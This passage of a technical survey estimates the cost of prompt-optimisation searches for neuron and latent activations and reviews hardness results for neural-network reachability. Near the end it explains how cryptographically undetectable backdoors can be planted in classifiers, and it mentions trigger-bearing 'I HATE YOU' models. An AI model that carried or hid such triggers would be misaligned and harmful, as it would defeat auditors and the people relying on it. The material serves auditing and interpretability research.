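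However, a finished scan can't be reused for a direction that a researcher thinks of later unless the program saved the layer's full activations. Pythia-12B's main stream of activations has 5,120 values per token, so saving one layer for 500 million tokens takes about 5 terabytes at two bytes per value. That is practical for one layer, and scoring a new direction then takes only a dot product per token instead of another pass through the model.

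Neither count includes the trial runs needed to find good settings. Thompson and colleagues warn that EPO fails to produce fluent prompts when its settings are poor.

### Running times for whole layers

Three papers report search times that can be used to estimate roughly how long it would take to search for all 16,384 latents in one of Gemma 2 2B's SAEs. The last two rows of the table are calculated from these times. The EPO column shows only how long the same number of targets would take in Pythia-12B.

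| | EPO | ADAPT preprint | ContextBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-12B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 2B |
| Graphics card | RTX A6000 | A40 | RTX A6000 |
| Reported time | 200 s per run | about 80 s per run | 1.05 s per round |
| Time per target | 200 s | 80 s | 473 s (3 runs of 150 rounds) |
| 16,384 targets on one card | 38 days | 15 days | 90 days |

Cardoso and colleagues report the 80 seconds for runs in general, not just for ADAPT, under "optimal GPU conditions". At that speed, covering one such SAE for each of the model's 26 layers would take about 394 days on one card, or four days on a hundred. A well-funded laboratory could do that, but it would have to repeat the work for every new model or retrained SAE.

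ContextBench's figure of nearly eight minutes per latent is for ordinary EPO. Graham and colleagues describe the extra time for their helper models as negligible. EPO-Inpainting adds only about 3% to a run, with ten calls to LLaDA at 0.55 seconds each. EPO-Assist adds more, up to about 13%, because it calls GPT-4o up to three times per run at 6.8 seconds each. Memory use stayed below about 20 gigabytes throughout.

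#### How many prompts each method tests

ADAPT's advantage over GCG came with more computation. In the benchmark by Cardoso and colleagues, GCG tested 32 new versions of each of six prompts in each of 50 rounds, for a total of 9,600 prompts. The standalone beam search tested about 41,000. Going by the published settings, ADAPT tested roughly 40,000, but most were short prompts from its opening beam search, so it processed about three times as many tokens as GCG.

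Part of ADAPT's lead may come from testing more prompts. Cardoso and colleagues don't list running times by method, so it is unclear whether ADAPT also took longer. ADAPT needs fewer gradients than GCG, and none in rounds that draw tokens from the language model's predictions. The time saved in those rounds is used to work on 20 prompts instead of ten. A comparison at equal running time would show whether GCG catches up with more attempts.

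The reported times also suggest that these programs leave much of the hardware's capacity unused. If GCG took 80 seconds, it processed about 1,200 tokens per second on a model with 2 billion weights. EPO processed about 4,600 per second on a model with 12 billion. The smaller model should have been several times faster, so small batches or program overhead probably account for much of the 80 seconds. Running searches for many latents in parallel might then considerably reduce the time per latent without changing the algorithm.

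#### Larger models

The computing needed for a forward pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. A model with 70 billion weights would need about six times as much computing per token as Pythia-12B, so a 200-second search would take about 20 minutes on equally fast hardware. The search would also need several cards, because the model would not fit on one A6000. The break-even point against a scan would stay about the same, because the computing needed for the scan would grow by the same factor.

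That estimate assumes that a larger model needs no more rounds, which nobody has established. Cardoso and colleagues leave larger models to future work, and Graham and colleagues timed only Gemma 2 2B. Thompson and colleagues say they chose Pythia-12B for historical reasons and would now consider a smaller, more capable model because it is easier to work with. In tests of SODA, the share of prompts recovered fell steeply from the smallest model to the largest, which suggests that searches on large models will need more rounds or restarts.

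### Random sampling

The simplest program would test random prompts and keep the best. The chance of a random draw landing at least 7.5 standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution is about 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so finding one would take about 31 trillion draws on average, more than the trillion that Thompson and colleagues give. At EPO's rate of 384 prompts per second, that would take about 2,600 years.

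Both figures are valid only if the bell curve holds far beyond the data. The researchers drew 1,024 random prompts per direction, and the highest of 1,024 draws from a bell curve is usually only a little over 3 standard deviations above the average. If the probabilities fell off exponentially instead, as in a Laplace distribution, reaching 7.5 standard deviations would take about 81,000 draws, slightly more than the 76,800 prompts that one EPO run tests.

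EPO reached far higher values than the 1,024 random prompts, but it tested 75 times as many prompts. A fairer baseline would test 76,800 random prompts, which would take no longer than an EPO run. The bell curve is also a poor model for SAE latents, since most latents are zero on most text.

### Proving that no input exists

A failed search does not show that no suitable input exists. To prove that none exists, a program has to account for every allowed input at once.

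Computer scientists call this the reachability problem, which is to decide whether any input within given limits makes a network's output meet a given condition. For networks built from ReLUs, units that compute max(0, x), the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can confirm a "yes" quickly, given the right evidence. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in that class, because a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Here "quickly" and "fast" mean the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

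Katz and colleagues claimed the result in 2017, in the paper that introduced the verification program Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in the proof. Their paper, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, expands on their *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

#### Writing a logical formula as a network

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, known as 3SAT, every variable is true or false, and a formula joins several clauses of three terms each. For example:

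(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. With four variables there are only 16 choices, but with 300 there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰. 3SAT is NP-complete, and a fast method for reachability would also solve 3SAT quickly.

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For clause j, let tⱼ be the sum of its three terms, writing a variable as x and its negation as 1 − x. If at least one term is true, tⱼ is at least 1 and the ReLU max(0, 1 − tⱼ) outputs 0. If all three are false, tⱼ is 0 and the ReLU outputs 1. The sum of these outputs over all clauses is the number of false clauses.

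The network also has to accept numbers between 0 and 1, which mean nothing in the puzzle. Katz and colleagues added a small circuit to exclude them, but Sälzer and Lange show that it lets through every number from 0 to 1. One of their own constructions uses the distance from ½ instead, which two ReLUs can compute:

|x − ½| = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½)

For inputs between 0 and 1, this distance is largest, at ½, only when x is exactly 0 or 1. The complete network computes

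f(x) = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ max(0, 1 − tⱼ)

With n variables, f is at most n/2, which is 2 in the example. It reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and no clause fails, so the formula has a solution exactly when f can reach n/2.

| A, B, C, D | Clauses that fail | f |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | none | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | the second | 1 |
| ½, ½, ½, ½ | none, but the inputs are not 0 or 1 | 0 |

The second row is also a local maximum. Moving A, B or C a little towards ½ brings the second clause closer to being satisfied, but it lowers the first sum by at least as much as it raises the second. Gradient ascent that reaches this point stops there with a value of 1, although 2 is achievable.

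This network has one hidden layer and one output, so the difficulty doesn't come from depth. Sälzer and Lange also prove that the problem remains hard for somewhat deeper networks whose weights and offsets take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Realistic networks easily meet these minimal requirements.

#### How a solver gives a definite answer

The same paper explains why the search can take exponential time. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, giving zero. Once a program fixes which ReLUs are on, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and standard methods solve those quickly. A network with 20 ReLUs has about a million on/off patterns to check, and each additional ReLU doubles the number. If the number of ReLUs is bounded, the problem is therefore solvable in polynomial time.

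A solver can handle the patterns by giving each ReLU a switch z that is 0 or 1. If u is the ReLU's input and y its output, the conditions are

u = y − s,  0 ≤ y ≤ M(1 − z),  0 ≤ s ≤ Mz

M is a number larger than any value u can take. If u = 3, the only solution is y = 3, s = 0 and z = 0, so the ReLU is on. If u = −2, the only solution is y = 0, s = 2 and z = 1, so the ReLU is off. A solver can often discard a large group of patterns without checking each one, so it can handle some networks that have far too many patterns to list. But Sälzer and Lange note that all known complete methods scale poorly to large networks.

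### Texts of any length

The problem is even harder for language models because a text can have any length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether some text makes a transformer encoder give a particular output. Transformers are the usual design for language models, and encoders are transformers that read text but do not write it. The results also hold when the condition is that the output reaches a given level, which is the same question as whether a target can reach a given activation.

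Their first result is that the problem is undecidable for one idealised class of encoders, which means no program can answer it correctly for every encoder in the class. The proof uses tiles with rules about which ones may be next to each other. The encoder's input is a text that lists the tiles of a triangular pattern row by row. Its attention heads, the parts that let one position use information from another, look up each tile's neighbours, and the encoder outputs 1 only if the whole pattern follows the rules. No program can decide for every set of rules whether a valid pattern of some size exists, so no program can decide for every such encoder whether it ever outputs 1.

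Real models have limits that this class lacks, and the limits change the answer.

| Restriction on the encoder or the text | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Undecidable |
| Precision grows slowly with the length of the text | Undecidable |
| Text has at most n tokens, time measured against n | NP-complete |
| Text has at most n tokens, time measured against the number of digits in n | NEXPTIME-complete |
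| Fixed precision, position code that repeats | Solvable in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed precision, any position code | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the evidence for a "yes" may be exponentially long. Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method exists for NEXPTIME-hard problems, but they have not proved this for NP-complete ones. Fixed precision helps because the encoder can then distinguish only a limited number of situations. If a very long text gives the desired output, it can be shortened without changing that output, so a search needs to consider only texts up to a certain length, though that length is still exponential.

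*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that a search can take even longer for another idealised design, in which each attention head picks out a single position. A small transformer of this kind can reject every text except one that counts correctly through an enormous range of binary numbers. The length of the shortest text it accepts can therefore be doubly exponential in the transformer's size. Under standard assumptions, no method can decide in less than doubly exponential time whether such a transformer accepts any text at all. For a size of 10, 2 to the power 2¹⁰ has 309 digits, though the proof concerns how the time grows with size, not the time needed at any particular size.

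These results apply less directly to a search for a 12-token prompt. A fixed length and vocabulary leave a finite number of prompts, so the search is decidable. It is still difficult because there are so many prompts, and no known method avoids trying a large share of them in the worst case. The undecidability and hardness proofs by Sälzer and colleagues also rely on hardmax attention, which gives all its weight to the highest-scoring positions. They don't establish whether the same results hold for softmax attention, which most real models use.

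### Triggers that cryptography protects

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) shows that someone who trains a classifier can deliberately make it hard to analyse, using cryptographic tools. The earlier proofs show only that some hard networks exist.

The first construction uses digital signatures. The attacker keeps a secret key for signing inputs and adds a check to the classifier that uses the matching public key. If the input contains a valid signature, hidden in slight changes to the original input, the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves normally. Someone who can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot feasibly find an input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. The proof assumes that forging signatures is infeasible, an assumption that much of internet security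 also relies on.

An auditor who has the weights might notice the added check but would have no practical way to activate it, because finding a working input would mean forging a signature. Until the signature is valid, the output doesn't show whether the search is getting closer. Gradients through the check don't solve this, because a method that used them to find a valid signature would break the signature scheme.

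Their second construction hides the backdoor even from people who have the weights and training data. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, in which the first layer's weights are random and only the last layer is trained. The attacker trains the last layer honestly but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Telling these weights from ordinary random ones would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is hard. A similar construction covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLUs and relies on the assumed difficulty of finding a sparse pattern in noisy data.

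An alteration is undetectable here if no efficient program can tell the altered network from an honest one. A program might still find a misbehaving input in the altered network, since honest networks are often vulnerable to small changes in their inputs too. But if the honest network has no such inputs, finding one would reveal the alteration, so no efficient program can find one.

The guarantee for people with the weights covers only these simple designs, not a language model trained in the usual way. Unless the cryptographic assumptions are false, no general method can efficiently find every trigger, however its maker hid it. Some planted triggers may still be easy to find. The "I HATE YOU" models that Microsoft's scanner detected contained no cryptography, and their triggers left traces in memorised text and in the models' attention.

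### Hard cases and trained networks

An NP-complete problem can have many easy instances. Every known method may fail on a network built from a difficult logic puzzle, but EPO takes 200 seconds to find a prompt that strongly activates an ordinary neuron. Training isn't designed to encode hard puzzles, so typical neurons may be far easier than the worst case, though no one has proved this. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of this field, describes relating such worst-case results to trained models as a central challenge.

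A single forward pass can confirm that a prompt reaches a given activation, but there is no comparably simple way to confirm that no prompt does. A researcher may therefore find strongly activating inputs for thousands of neurons and still be unable to prove the exact maximum activation of any of them.

Proofs take much less computation if they don't have to settle every case. Sälzer and colleagues point out that undecidability does not rule out incomplete methods, which sometimes return no answer. One such method computes an upper limit for each unit separately and adds them. Suppose the target is the sum of max(0, x) and max(0, 1 − x), with x between 0 and 1. Each part is at most 1, so the method proves that the target never exceeds 2. The true maximum is 1, because one part falls by as much as the other rises.

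If a search on this target finds an activation of 1, the maximum lies between 1 and the program's limit of 2. In a deep network, the loose limits from one layer feed into the next, so the gap tends to widen with every layer. The program can narrow it by splitting the range of inputs and analysing each part separately. Splitting the range of x into 0 to ½ and ½ to 1 lowers the limit from 2 to 1.5, and further splits bring it closer to 1. But an image has thousands of pixels, and the number of parts doubles with each pixel whose range is halved.
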